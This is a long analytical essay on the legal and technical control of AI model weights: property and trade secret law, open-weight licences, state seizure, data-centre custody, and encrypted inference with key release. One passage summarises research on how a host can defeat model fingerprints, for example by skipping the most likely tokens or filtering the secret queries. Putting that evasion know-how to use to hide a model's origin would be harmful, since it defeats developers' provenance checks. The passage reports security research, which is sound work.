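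Model weights are hard to fit within the legal definition of a database, which is a collection of independent materials, arranged systematically and individually accessible. Weights are individually accessible in a sense, because an operator can look up any one of them. But the Court of Justice has held that materials are independent only if they keep their informative value when separated, and a single weight means nothing without the others.

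The right also requires investment in obtaining, checking or presenting the database's contents. In 2004 the Court of Justice refused to count money that a horse-racing authority had spent on creating its data, and training looks more like creating data than obtaining it. A developer could argue that training extracts the weights from existing text, as a surveyor obtains measurements from a landscape, but this argument is weak because the weights do not exist before training. Even if it succeeded, the EU right belongs only to EU nationals and residents and to companies with a genuine base there. This excludes most American developers, unless a European subsidiary made the investment. The training data are a more natural candidate for the right, since a well-organised collection of documents can be a database regardless of the model's status.

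### Weights as personal property

English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property. Things in possession are physical objects, and things in action are rights enforceable only through the courts, such as debts. Bitcoin seemed to be neither. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, which became law that December, therefore provides that a thing can be the object of personal property rights even if it belongs to neither kind.

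The Act leaves the courts to decide what qualifies. The Law Commission, which proposed the reform, thought an asset should be "rivalrous", meaning that one person's use of it necessarily limits another's. A bitcoin is rivalrous because its owner can spend it only once, whereas many people can use copies of the same file at once. English judges have long been reluctant to treat information as property. In 1979 they held that a student who had secretly read an exam paper in advance could not be guilty of stealing the information in it. The Act removes an obstacle to treating weights as property but gives judges little reason to do so.

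American states differ on whether someone can sue over digital files for conversion, the wrongful taking of property. New York's highest court ruled in 2007 that a man could bring such a claim against his former employer after it kept his electronic records and locked him out of them. That ruling would help a developer whose cloud provider refused to return the developer's only copy of the weights. It less clearly helps against a thief who copies the weights and leaves the original in place. Germany's Civil Code limits "things" to physical objects, so a person can own a drive in that sense but not the file on it.

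### A stolen copy running abroad

Suppose an engineer at a Californian developer copies the weights of an unreleased model onto a drive and sells the drive to a company abroad. The company runs the model on its own servers and charges customers for its answers.

The developer has a strong case against the engineer for breach of contract and theft of trade secrets. A federal court can order the engineer to hand over every copy and pay damages, which it can triple if the theft was deliberate. In extraordinary circumstances, it can have officers seize the drive before the engineer hears of the lawsuit. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges. But the engineer probably can't afford to cover the loss, and the foreign company still has the model.

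That company has no contract with the developer, so the case against it depends on trade secret law. It is liable in all three jurisdictions if it knew or should have known that the weights were stolen. The American statute also applies to conduct abroad if an act that furthered the theft took place in the United States, and the copying in California should qualify. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld damages for a Chinese radio maker's worldwide sales on this basis. The developer can collect such a judgment from any American bank accounts the company has. Elsewhere, the developer has to persuade a local court to recognise the judgment or sue again under local law. A court in Paris or London could order a company within its jurisdiction to stop using the weights and destroy its copies.

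If the company bought the drive from a plausible broker and suspected nothing, it has done nothing wrong until somebody warns it. After that it must normally stop using the weights, though EU and British judges can let it continue for a reasonable fee if stopping would do disproportionate harm. The developer would be better off if weights were ordinary property. In English law, someone who buys a stolen car is usually liable to its owner, however innocent the buyer is, but in 2007 the House of Lords confined this kind of claim, called conversion, to physical objects. Conversion would therefore require the company to return the drive but not the file.

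| Person | Claim that survives | What a court could enforce |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer | Breach of contract, trade secret theft | Return of copies, damages, prison |
| A buyer who knew | Trade secret misappropriation | An order to stop and pay, where the buyer has assets or servers within a court's reach |
| A buyer who did not know | None until warned, then misappropriation | An order to stop, or a fee in its place |
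| Someone who downloads the weights after the buyer has published them widely | Probably none in trade secret law, and perhaps copyright in the UK | Probably nothing |

The law firm Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* observes that lawsuits and prosecutions often fail when the people who profit from a theft are overseas. The US government has begun to use sanctions instead. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes the first case under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, in February 2026, against a Russian broker of stolen American trade secrets, his company and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. In October the State Department used the same law against Ding's start-up and four entities in the group of the Chinese venture investor MiraclePlus,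 and barred Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds.

The government can impose these measures without winning a trial against the companies it names. The measures can make a stolen model much less profitable for a company that needs American investors, banks or suppliers. However, the developer cannot require the government to impose them or keep them in place, and the company still has the stolen copy.

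### When a state takes the model

Legal title to model weights protects an owner less against a government than against a thief, because a government can change the law or use a power it already has. If a government takes the weights, the owner can usually expect compensation.

Under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, the government may take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. Seizing a hall of servers would plainly be a taking. For weights, the most useful precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned research data that Monsanto, a chemical company, had submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so a developer does not need a copyright to claim compensation. The Court also held that Monsanto could not stop the agency from using the data, since it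 could sue for compensation afterwards. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted after Congress changed the disclosure rules, because it then knew what the agency might do with them. A developer's claim to compensation for weights it hands over for a government safety test could therefore depend on the terms it accepted.

Just compensation normally means market value, measured by the owner's loss rather than the government's gain. Because weights can be copied, that loss depends on what the government does with its copy. If an army keeps the copy secret and uses it only on its own networks, the developer can still sell the model to everyone else and may lose no more than a licence fee. If the government publishes the weights, the developer could lose nearly the whole value of the model.

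The government also needs legal authority to seize property. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authorization from Congress. A developer can therefore challenge a seizure that no statute permits. The outcome would depend largely on what existing laws allow, including the Defense Production Act, which the Department of War threatened to use against Anthropic in 2026.

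European owners have similar protection, but the state has more latitude over compensation. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires fair compensation, paid in good time. The European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds the United Kingdom, normally requires a payment reasonably related to the property's value, but the European Court of Human Rights has accepted less than full market value, for instance when Britain nationalised its shipbuilders. In domestic law, the UK Parliament can go further and remove a right to compensation altogether. In 1964 the House of Lords held that the government owed the Burmah Oil Company compensation for installations that British forces had destroyed in 1942 to keep them from the Japanese army. Parliament then abolished the right to such compensation retrospectively through the War Damage Act 1965, and the company got nothing from the judgment.

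If a developer stores weights on servers abroad, the foreign government may seize them. Since a 1964 case about Cuban sugar, American courts have generally declined to question a foreign state's seizure of property on its own territory, although Congress has narrowed that rule. If the developer's home country has an investment treaty with that state, the developer may be able to bring a claim before international arbitrators, but they would usually award money and leave the weights with the foreign government.

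## What licences on open-weight models still control

A developer that publishes its weights gives up trade secret protection and lets anyone take custody of them. It can still attach a licence that lets people use them on certain conditions.

### Conditions in current licences

Some developers release models under licences with few conditions. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025 under the MIT licence, which requires people who pass on copies to include the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache 2.0 also requires them to mark changed files, and its patent licence ends for anyone who sues claiming that the software infringes a patent. Neither licence restricts what people use a model for or the size of the businesses that may use it.

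Google's newest Gemma models use the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to its *Gemma 4* (2026). Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, last revised in April 2026, still covers the older models. Those terms ban a list of uses, and anyone who distributes an older Gemma model must impose the same bans on recipients. The terms also cover models trained to imitate Gemma. Google reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", which it could do on a service it runs but not on someone else's disconnected computer.

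The same phrase appears in the 2022 licence for the first version of Stable Diffusion. This is one of the responsible AI licences, or RAILs, which permit any use not on a list of harmful ones. Its list includes giving medical advice and producing information for law enforcement or asylum procedures.

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) sets conditions on company size and naming as well as use. Companies that already had more than 700 million users when Llama 4 came out need Meta's permission, which Meta can refuse. Companies that reach that size later do not. Anyone who distributes Llama must display "Built with Llama", and any published model trained with Llama or its outputs must have a name beginning with "Llama". A licensee loses the licence if it sues claiming that Llama infringes its intellectual property. Meta can also terminate the licence for any breach, after which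 the licensee must delete the model.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also withholds the rights to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the EU. They may still use other companies' products that contain the models.

Moonshot AI's licences have become stricter. For Kimi K2, in July 2025, the company added one condition to the MIT licence: a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the model's name. Under the K3 licence, quoted in Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), a business that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before using K3 commercially if its group has taken in more than $20 million over any twelve months. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* points out that almost every cloud platform that resells models is above this threshold. Companies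 should still be able to run K3 for free if only their own staff use it.

### Conditions and promises

A licence has legal force if using the weights without it would break the law, or if users have promised something in return for it. Using the weights outside the licence can be infringement if copyright covers them. If it does not, which is more likely in the United States and the EU, the developer has to rely on a contract. Meta's Llama 4 licence leaves open whether copyright applies. It covers whatever "intellectual property or other rights" Meta has in the model, and it disclaims any warranty of title.

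The leading American case on open-source licences concerned software for programming the chips in model trains. Robert Jacobsen ran a project that gave the software away. He accused Matthew Katzer, whose company sold a competing product, of copying files without including the authors' names, copyright notices and record of changes that the licence required. The trial judge thought Katzer had at most broken a promise, which lawyers call a covenant.

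In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit disagreed with the lower court and treated the terms of Jacobsen's licence as conditions, not covenants. The licence allowed people to copy and modify the files "provided that" they did certain things, and under California law those words usually create a condition. A user who ignores a condition has no permission and so infringes the copyright, while a user who breaks a covenant still has permission and is liable only for breach of contract.

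This made it easier for Jacobsen to ask for an injunction, a court order to stop. He needed one because the software was free, and both sides admitted there might be no way to calculate damages for breach of contract. The trial judge later refused the injunction for lack of evidence of harm, and the parties settled in 2010.

Nobody disputed Jacobsen's copyright, but a model developer would first have to prove that it had one. If it succeeded, some clauses would probably count as conditions. Meta's licence states that companies above the 700 million threshold "are not authorized" to use Llama 4 without Meta's consent, which plainly limits the permission. The rule about names reads more like a promise. Without a copyright, the distinction hardly matters, because both clauses are then only contract terms.

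### People who never agreed

A contract can protect something that copyright does not. In 1996 a federal appeals court in Chicago held a buyer to the licence on a CD-ROM of telephone listings, although it assumed that the listings were not protected by copyright. But it added that the licence would not bind someone who found the disc in the street.

Developers try to avoid this problem by treating use as agreement. Meta's licence applies to anyone who clicks "I Accept" and to anyone who uses or distributes any part of the model. A click is good evidence of consent, but use alone is much weaker evidence. In 2002 another appeals court refused to bind people who had downloaded free software from Netscape, because they could have downloaded it without scrolling down to the terms.

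Suppose a start-up clicks to accept a model licence that forbids law enforcement uses. It fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on shipping records and posts the result without any terms. The customs ministry from the earlier example downloads the fine-tuned model to look for smugglers. Another company then trains its own model on the answers the ministry publishes.

| Person | If copyright covers the weights | If it does not |
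|---|---|---|
| The start-up | Liable for infringement, breach of contract or both | Liable for breach of contract |
| The ministry | May infringe by copying the model, even in good faith | Probably not liable |
| The company that trains on the answers | Probably not liable, since it has copied no weights | Probably not liable, since it has agreed to nothing |

After fine-tuning a model, the start-up is still bound by the licence terms it accepted. Under Meta's licence, people own the changes they make to Llama, but Meta still owns the original model. It is harder for the original developer to bind whoever receives the modified model next, so the older Gemma terms require each distributor to bind the next recipient. If one distributor ignores this rule, the terms do not bind later recipients.

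Developers may also find it hard to tell what a modified model came from. Cursor launched its Composer 2 coding model in March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, Cursor confirmed the origin after users spotted references to Kimi, but said only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had come from the base model. A poster on the programmers' forum Hacker News quoted the K2.5 licence, which required large commercial products, including those built on derivative works, to display the model's name. But in a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described its access through the hosting company Fireworks AI as part of an "authorized commercial partnership". No court therefore had to decide how much retraining it takes before a licence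 no longer applies.

### Llama and the Chinese military

A harder test came in June 2024, when six Chinese researchers who had no partnership with Llama's developer described ChatBIT, a chatbot they had built from a Llama model to gather intelligence and support operational decisions. They came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that the researchers had added only 100,000 military dialogue records and did not say whether the model had been put into service.

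Meta's terms prohibited military use, and its director of public policy called any use by the PLA "unauthorized". Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* reports that a spokesperson also argued that one "outdated" version of an American model was irrelevant when China was investing so heavily in AI. Pomfret and Pang noted that Meta had few ways to enforce its terms because the models were public.

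It is unclear which licence terms applied. Pomfret and Pang identify the base model as Llama 2 13B, released in February 2023. But SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide* dates Llama 2 to July of that year and the first Llama, which Meta licensed only for research, to February. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* calls the base model Llama-13B. If the researchers used the first Llama, they may never have agreed to a licence, because its weights leaked online soon after release.

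Meta could have declared the licence terminated and demanded that the researchers delete the model. To enforce the demand, it would have needed a court with power over military institutes in Beijing and a way to check that no copies remained. Meta had more success with GitHub, a code-sharing site that responds to copyright notices. In March 2023 it sent GitHub a notice about a tool for downloading the leaked weights, and GitHub took the tool down without a court ruling on whether copyright covered the weights.

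Llama's ban on military use probably had more effect in the United States than in China. Days after the ChatBIT story, Meta announced that American national security agencies and contractors, including Lockheed Martin, could use Llama. A large arms manufacturer with lawyers and American assets had good reason to wait for that permission.

### What a fingerprint can prove

Some developers look for technical ways to recognise their models, such as fingerprints. A fingerprint is usually a secret question with an unusual answer. The developer either trains the model to give this answer or searches for a question that the model already answers differently from all others. If a company's service later gives the same answer, it is probably running that model or a descendant of it.

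Fingerprinting can work well when the people responsible care about their reputation. The makers of Llama3-V, a model released in 2024, did not properly credit the model they derived it from. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) reports that public scrutiny using this kind of test eventually led to Llama3-V's withdrawal.

Fingerprints can also survive ordinary changes to a model. In the *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) experiments, most models kept theirs after further training on general instructions or medical conversations. The fingerprints also survived quantisation, which saves memory by storing each weight less precisely.

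A host that wants to hide a model's origin is a more serious problem. Nasery and colleagues attacked ten fingerprinting schemes as such a host could, with the weights and knowledge of the method but without the secret questions. The attacks defeated every fingerprint in eight schemes, 94% in another and 65% in the last, while the models remained useful to ordinary customers.

One of the attacks exploits the training that inserts a fingerprint, which makes the model almost certain to give the secret answer. The host's software skips the most likely words at the start of a reply, so the model gives a less likely answer and the developer's test fails. A developer can accept looser matches, but Nasery and colleagues found stronger attacks that defeated this too. Other schemes use questions that look like gibberish, which a host can filter out.

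Even a reliable fingerprint proves only where a model came from. The developer would still have to show that the host was bound by a licence and had broken it. The developer would also need to query the model, which it cannot do if the model runs on a closed military network.

### Models that need permission to answer

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for owners to control each use of a published model. The name stands for "open-access, monetizable and loyal". Users would run the model on their own machines. For each question, they would send the owner a coded version and get back a token, made with the owner's secret key, that works only for that question. With the right token, the answer must closely match the original model's, and without it the answer must differ enough to be much less useful. The owner could therefore veto any use without having custody of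 the copy.

Because users have the whole model, they can delete an ordinary line of code that checks the token. Cheng and colleagues therefore want to build the check into the model's own calculations, so that removing it would ruin the model. They prove that this is possible with indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for scrambling programs, but no one has made that technique practical for large models.

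They also prove that no scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers, because the answers contain enough information to reconstruct what the model does. In their formula, the number of answers sufficient to train a close imitation grows with the model's complexity and with 1/ε², where ε is the error the imitator will tolerate, so halving that error takes roughly four times as many answers. An owner can limit the number of tokens it issues, but this also limits how much paying customers can use the model.

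In slides on *OML* (2025), Cheng considers encrypting all the weights so that only the owner can decrypt the answers, and estimates that this would make the model about a thousand times slower. The proposal began as a white paper for a start-up called Sentient, and the version that exists, OML 1.0, does not require permission in advance and relies on fingerprints instead. Hosts promise to report and pay for their use, and the owner tests public services for cheating, which can catch some dishonest hosts after the fact. Cheng cites experiments in which researchers embedded 24,576 fingerprints in a small Llama model without reducing its usefulness, but acknowledges that OML 1.0 cannot detect private use or take back access once a host has the model.

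### Who still needs the developer's permission

Releasing a model's weights does not transfer ownership, so the developer keeps any copyright it had. It also keeps custody of its own copies and operational control of its own service, but it cannot direct or switch off the copies that other people run. Its licence gives it at most a limited veto over their use. The veto works best against businesses that operate openly, have assets within reach of a court and would rather pay than dispute whether copyright covers weights. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for companies, advises them to check the licensing history of any modified model before using it. A cautious company may therefore comply with a clause even if a court would not enforce it.

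The K3 licence suits this kind of veto well because it applies to hosts. Few people have the eight top-end accelerators that K3 needs, so most depend on cloud services, which advertise the models they offer. These services may also want good relations with Moonshot AI, which decides when to release its next model. TechNode reports that Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its applications and paid interface before publishing the weights.

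The same clause may also give the American government a veto. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has suggested that courts might treat downloading published weights as a transfer of information exempt from trade restrictions. The government could much more easily forbid a contract between an American host and Moonshot AI. Interconnected notes that it could block the contract as a transaction with a foreign adversary, or put Moonshot AI on a sanctions list. Neither measure would stop a ministry abroad that was already running K3 on its own machines.

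## Holding the machines, and encrypting what they hold

A ministry that runs Kimi K3 on its own machines has custody of a model, and so does a cloud company that stores a closed model for its developer. Their contracts are quite different, but in a dispute the value of custody depends on what the holder can do to the machines and the model file without help.

### What a custodian can do alone

Most simply, a custodian can cut the power, which stops the model for all its users at once. It can also lock the doors and disconnect the network to keep the owner's engineers from reaching the machines in person or remotely. It can take out the disks and, if the weights on them are unencrypted, copy the weights and run the model on other machines. It can also keep the model running after the owner has ordered a shutdown.

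Being able to cut the power or lock the doors gives the custodian only a veto. A readable copy of the weights is more useful in a long dispute. In the customs case, the cloud company in country B could shut out both the developer and the ministry on the day their letters arrived, but it would need weights it could read to keep the service running without the developer.

### What a custodian needs from others

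If its electricity is cut off, a server hall stops when its batteries and generator fuel run out. Without engineers, it may run for weeks, until a component fails or the software crashes in a way that nobody on site understands. A model can run without software updates, but known security holes stay open, and the custodian may have to take the machines off the network. Over months and years, accelerators fail, and a custodian under sanctions has to buy replacements through middlemen or strip other machines for parts, as Russian airlines have done with aircraft.

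A working site is hard to replace, which strengthens whoever has one. Cruzes points out that operators can install chips fairly quickly, while grids, substations, cooling systems and permits take much longer. A custodian can demand more from users who would find it harder to move their work elsewhere. Batch analysis is the easiest work to move because it can wait for a free machine. A ministry that reads cargo declarations overnight could therefore switch sites more easily than one whose officers need an answer at the dock.

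### The building, the machines and the country

Several parties may each hold some of the custodian's abilities. A property company may run the building and supply power and cooling, while a cloud company owns the servers, which stand in a locked cage. The property company can switch off the electricity but usually has no password for the servers. The cloud company can read unencrypted disks and change the software, even from another continent. The state where the building stands can send police to take possession from either company, hold up spare parts at the border or order the grid operator to disconnect the site. After a raid, though, officials may be unable to operate the machines until the cloud company's staff cooperate.

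Another state may also give orders. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) explains that a state can claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over its own nationals, including companies, wherever they act. The United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad. If the cloud company in the customs case had its headquarters in country A, A's regulator could order it to shut the ministry out while B's government ordered it to keep the service running. Richardson and colleagues stress that claiming jurisdiction does not in itself give a state control, which depends on enforcement, international agreements and whether the company cooperates.

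To estimate how often such claims could arise, they compiled a list of 775 existing and planned data centres, supercomputers and clouds outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, they operated 56% by value. Chinese companies operated 8% of all projects and 5% by value. Countries other than the United States and China had domestic operators for only 10% of the projects.

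These figures are rough. The researchers stopped collecting data in 2024, before much of the current building boom, and they relied on public announcements, which are scarce for China. They also found no operator for 53% of the projects, which account for 36% of the value, so the American share could be considerably higher. Even so, the figures suggest that having a data centre on its territory does not by itself give a country control over it.

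### Whose territory, whose company, whose chips

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) assesses a country's position at three levels: how much AI computing power is on its territory, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies supplied the accelerators. It covers nine public cloud providers from the United States, China and Europe, which together have about 70% of the world market.

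The nine had 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large connected data centres, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Accelerators were available in 132 regions across 33 countries. Of these regions, 26 were in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the EU. Twenty-four countries had hardware suited to training, and the other nine had hardware only for inference. Brazil was the only country in South America with any accelerators, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

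American providers ran 87 of the AI regions, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI development*. Only 26 regions were in the United States, so roughly sixty of the American-run ones must have been abroad. At this point in their analysis, Hawkins and colleagues reserve the highest level of sovereignty for countries with data centres on their own territory run by domestically owned cloud companies. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualified.

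Chips are even more concentrated. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a chart based on the Oxford data, puts American chipmakers' share of accelerators at more than 95% and lists the United States and China as the only countries with domestic suppliers. The percentage probably applies only to accelerators in the clouds the census covers. The census also leaves out developers' own data centres, government supercomputers and smaller clouds, so some countries have more capacity than it suggests.

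The level that matters most depends on the dispute. Territory matters if a government wants to seize machines or keep a hospital system running in a crisis. A foreign cloud company can withdraw accounts, software support and staff within days. A foreign chipmaker ordinarily has little control over chips it has already sold, but it can refuse to sell more.

Cruzes's distinction between legal and operational sovereignty applies here too. A country may have full jurisdiction over a site but nobody who can see what the machines are doing or run them without the foreign company. Cloud companies now sell "sovereign" products to governments worried about this. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), reviews those of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. It concludes that they increase domestic control over computing, data and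 locally run models, but often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign suppliers without ending it.

### How an encrypted model starts

Encryption can take away much of what a custodian gains from having the machines. With encryption at rest, the developer scrambles the file of weights with a key, a long random number, before delivering it. The custodian can copy the scrambled file but cannot run it without the key.

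Keeping the weights encrypted is difficult while the model is running, because the chips need the actual weights for their calculations. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, notes that methods for calculating with encrypted numbers are still too immature for large-scale inference. The weights must therefore be readable somewhere inside the custodian's machines.

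They can be readable inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the machine. The hardware blocks every other program, including the host's operating system, from accessing that area's memory. It also disables the debugging tools that would let an administrator watch the protected program run. For a large model, the protection has to cover the ordinary processor, the accelerators, and the data that pass between them.

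The developer also needs to know that it is dealing with such an environment, not an ordinary server. When the environment starts, the hardware computes short numbers, called measurements, from the firmware, operating system and application inside it. Changing any of that software changes the measurements. The hardware signs them with a key that the chipmaker vouches for, producing an attestation, a cryptographic proof that the machine is running a particular approved configuration. In Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the proof must also include a fresh random number from whoever checks it, so that nobody can reuse an old proof.

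The next step is to release the key. Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describe a prototype that runs an encrypted model on sample health data in Microsoft's cloud:

1. The protected program creates a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which stays inside the protected area, can decrypt it.
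2. The program sends its measurements and public key to a verification service run by Intel, which made the processor. If the evidence is genuine, the service returns a signed token.
3. The program presents the token to a key broker, which compares the measurements with a list of approved values.
4. If they match, the broker asks a separate key store for the model's key. The store applies its own rules, so it can still refuse.
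5. If the store agrees, the broker encrypts the model's key so that only the protected program can read it, and sends it over.

The program then decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests. Nvidia's *Architecture Summary* says the host "can run the service, but it cannot read the model". Coded locks on nuclear weapons separate possession from use in a similar way.

### Who holds which key

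Several keys are involved, and the custodian has none of them in a form it can read.

| Key | Who holds it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| The model's key | The developer's key service, and the protected program while it needs the key | Decrypting the weights |
| An optional outer key | The developer's key service | Encrypting the model's key, so that the developer can store it next to the weights |
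| The program's private key | Only the protected program | Opening the message that contains the model's key |
| The chip's signing key | The hardware, with the chipmaker vouching for it | Signing attestations |

Where the key service runs affects who can override it. The easiest choice is the developer's account in the custodian's own cloud. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that somebody who takes over the developer's administrator account can edit the release rules and decrypt the weights. A developer that runs the service on its own machines avoids this risk, but has to protect the keys, secure the connection and check attestations correctly itself.

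The service can also run inside the protected environment, so that the key never leaves it. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this. RAND recommends those levels for dangerously capable models, which powerful states might try to steal. This protects well against theft, but it may weaken the developer's position in a dispute with the custodian. A developer that keeps the key on its own premises can withhold it. If the key is already in the custodian's building, the developer has to rely on the protected program to withhold it.

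Someone must also write that program, and everyone else has to trust it. If the developer alone builds it, the ministry cannot be sure that it does not send customs data to the developer. If the cloud company builds it, the developer has to worry that it could leak the model's weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting all parties inspect the source code. Each can then compile the code independently and check that the result matches the program in use.

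### When the key holder refuses

Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* includes a test in which the model's provider disables the key. The test passes if decryption fails during start-up and the service does not run. A developer can therefore have a veto over a model without physical access to the machines that hold it.

The developer's refusal takes effect when the program next requests the key. A model already in protected memory may keep working until a crash, a power cut or an update forces a restart, unless the developer has designed the program to request the key again at regular intervals. In the customs case, the cloud company might keep the ministry's service running for weeks after the developer disabled the key.

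| What the custodian wants to do | If the weights are unencrypted | If the developer controls the key |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the model | Cut the power | Cut the power |
| Take the model elsewhere | Copy the file | Copy a file it cannot read |
| Keep the model running | Carry on while parts and staff last | Carry on, perhaps only until the next restart |
| Restart the model | Load the weights again | Ask the developer for the key |
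| Change the software | Install what it likes | Install only versions on the approved list |

The custodian keeps its own veto. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* acknowledges that the operator can still switch off the machine, block the network or refuse to start the service. Either the developer or the custodian can therefore stop the model, and running it on the custodian's machine requires the cooperation of both.

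The ministry can be in the same position on its own premises. Nvidia proposes a design in which the customer houses the machines and controls what data go in and where the answers go, while the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights. The customer has custody of the hardware and operational control of the service, but still needs the developer's permission to restart the model. Officials who buy this arrangement to escape foreign dependence should find out who can disable the key.

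They should also ask about accidents. In Nvidia's tests, the service fails to start if the key store is down or the data needed to check an attestation have expired. Even a security fix changes the measurements, so the custodian has to wait for somebody to approve the new version.

A chipmaker that verifies attestations also has some hold over machines it sold years ago, which it would not have over ordinary servers. Intel documents a procedure in which its verification service sends evidence from an accelerator to Nvidia's service for checking. If either company stopped responding, or withdrew its backing for a particular chip, a model that relied on this procedure might not start. Intel also documents a local verifier for Nvidia chips, which could reduce the dependence on a remote service.

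### Splitting a key among three holders

If customers do not want the developer to be able to stop the service alone, the parties can split the key into shares. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that lets any two of three holders rebuild a key, while one holder alone learns nothing about it. It works because two points determine a straight line.

Suppose the key is 7. A real key has nearly eighty digits, but the method is the same. The parties pick a line that has the value 7 at *x* = 0 and a random slope, say *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The developer gets the point (1, 10), the ministry gets (2, 13) and a trustee in a neutral country gets (3, 16).

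The developer and the ministry can work out the slope from their two points, 13 − 10 = 3, and then go back one step from the developer's point to find the key, 10 − 3 = 7. The developer alone knows only that the line passes through (1, 10), and such a line can have any value at *x* = 0, so the developer learns nothing about the key. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so nobody can infer even the key's size from one share.

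If *k* out of *n* holders must agree to release a key, then any *n* − *k* + 1 holders can block it. Under a two-of-three scheme, two holders can start the model, and two must refuse to keep it from starting. If all three had to agree, each would have a veto. In the prototype that Bartock and colleagues describe, the broker and the key store must both approve, as in a two-of-two scheme, although one organisation could run both.

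Splitting a key only helps if the holders are independent. If country A's regulator held the third share instead of a neutral trustee, A's government might obtain two shares by ordering the developer to hand over its own. Putting the key back together is also risky, because anyone who sees the complete key can keep a copy. The holders should therefore send their shares separately to the protected program and let it reconstruct the key.

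The developer may not need the key if it still has an unencrypted copy of the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that such a copy normally exists before the developer prepares a model for deployment. For the most sensitive models, they suggest destroying that copy or training the model inside a protected environment from the start. Few commercial developers are likely to lock themselves out of their own product.

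### Speed and current use

Protection slows computation. Nvidia, which sells the hardware, claims that inference runs at up to 98% of its normal speed. *GPU Confidential Computing*, a technical blog post, cites a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's older Hopper chips in which the slowdown stayed below 7% for most requests and approached zero for larger models and longer texts. Drawing on a 2025 study, the post reports a slowdown of up to 41 times for training spread over several chips. Training slows this much because the chips exchange data constantly, and the system has to encrypt everything that crosses a chip's boundary.

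Public evidence on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips is more limited. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, published what they believe are the first public benchmarks. They work for Tinfoil, a company that runs all its models in protected environments. The earlier tests they found covered only Hopper, and nearly all used a single chip.

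According to Nvidia, its HGX servers with B200 or B300 chips can protect up to eight accelerators as a group. Kimi K3 therefore fits in one group of B300s, but on B200s it would need at least two groups and a secure connection between them.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer protected environments in their clouds. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell and the AI developer SpaceXAI as using its technology to protect model weights on customers' premises. Anthropic's work with Pattern Labs is a design study and does not establish that Anthropic runs Claude this way.

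Some companies use the same technology mainly to protect their users' data. Nvidia also announces on its page that its chips will help expand Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple's devices send these requests only to servers that can prove they are running software Apple has published for inspection. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a similar product, which Cohere operates but in which neither it, the cloud company nor the model's provider should be able to read a customer's prompts.

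This kind of privacy makes a developer's veto harder to use well. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post, predicts that such services will become the default and notes that a subpoena could not compel a provider to reveal users' queries. A developer that cannot read the queries may not notice when a customer breaks its rules. It can still withhold the key, but it may have no evidence for deciding whether to do so. If the customer accepts them, the parties could put automatic checks for misuse inside the protected program.

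### What the vendors leave out

Nvidia says its technology should keep administrators, and anyone else with privileged access to the host, storage or network, from reading the weights by ordinary means. The claim does not cover flaws in the software that runs the model, a dishonest or compromised administrator of the key service, physical attacks, or side channels, which are indirect leaks of information from working hardware.

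Researchers have published successful physical attacks on hardware of this kind. The risk may be tolerable in ordinary cloud computing, because a remote hacker cannot touch the machine and a dishonest employee has to avoid being noticed. But a custodian in open conflict with the developer has physical access and no need to hide. A government that has seized a server hall, for example, can keep the machines for years and bring in its best engineers.

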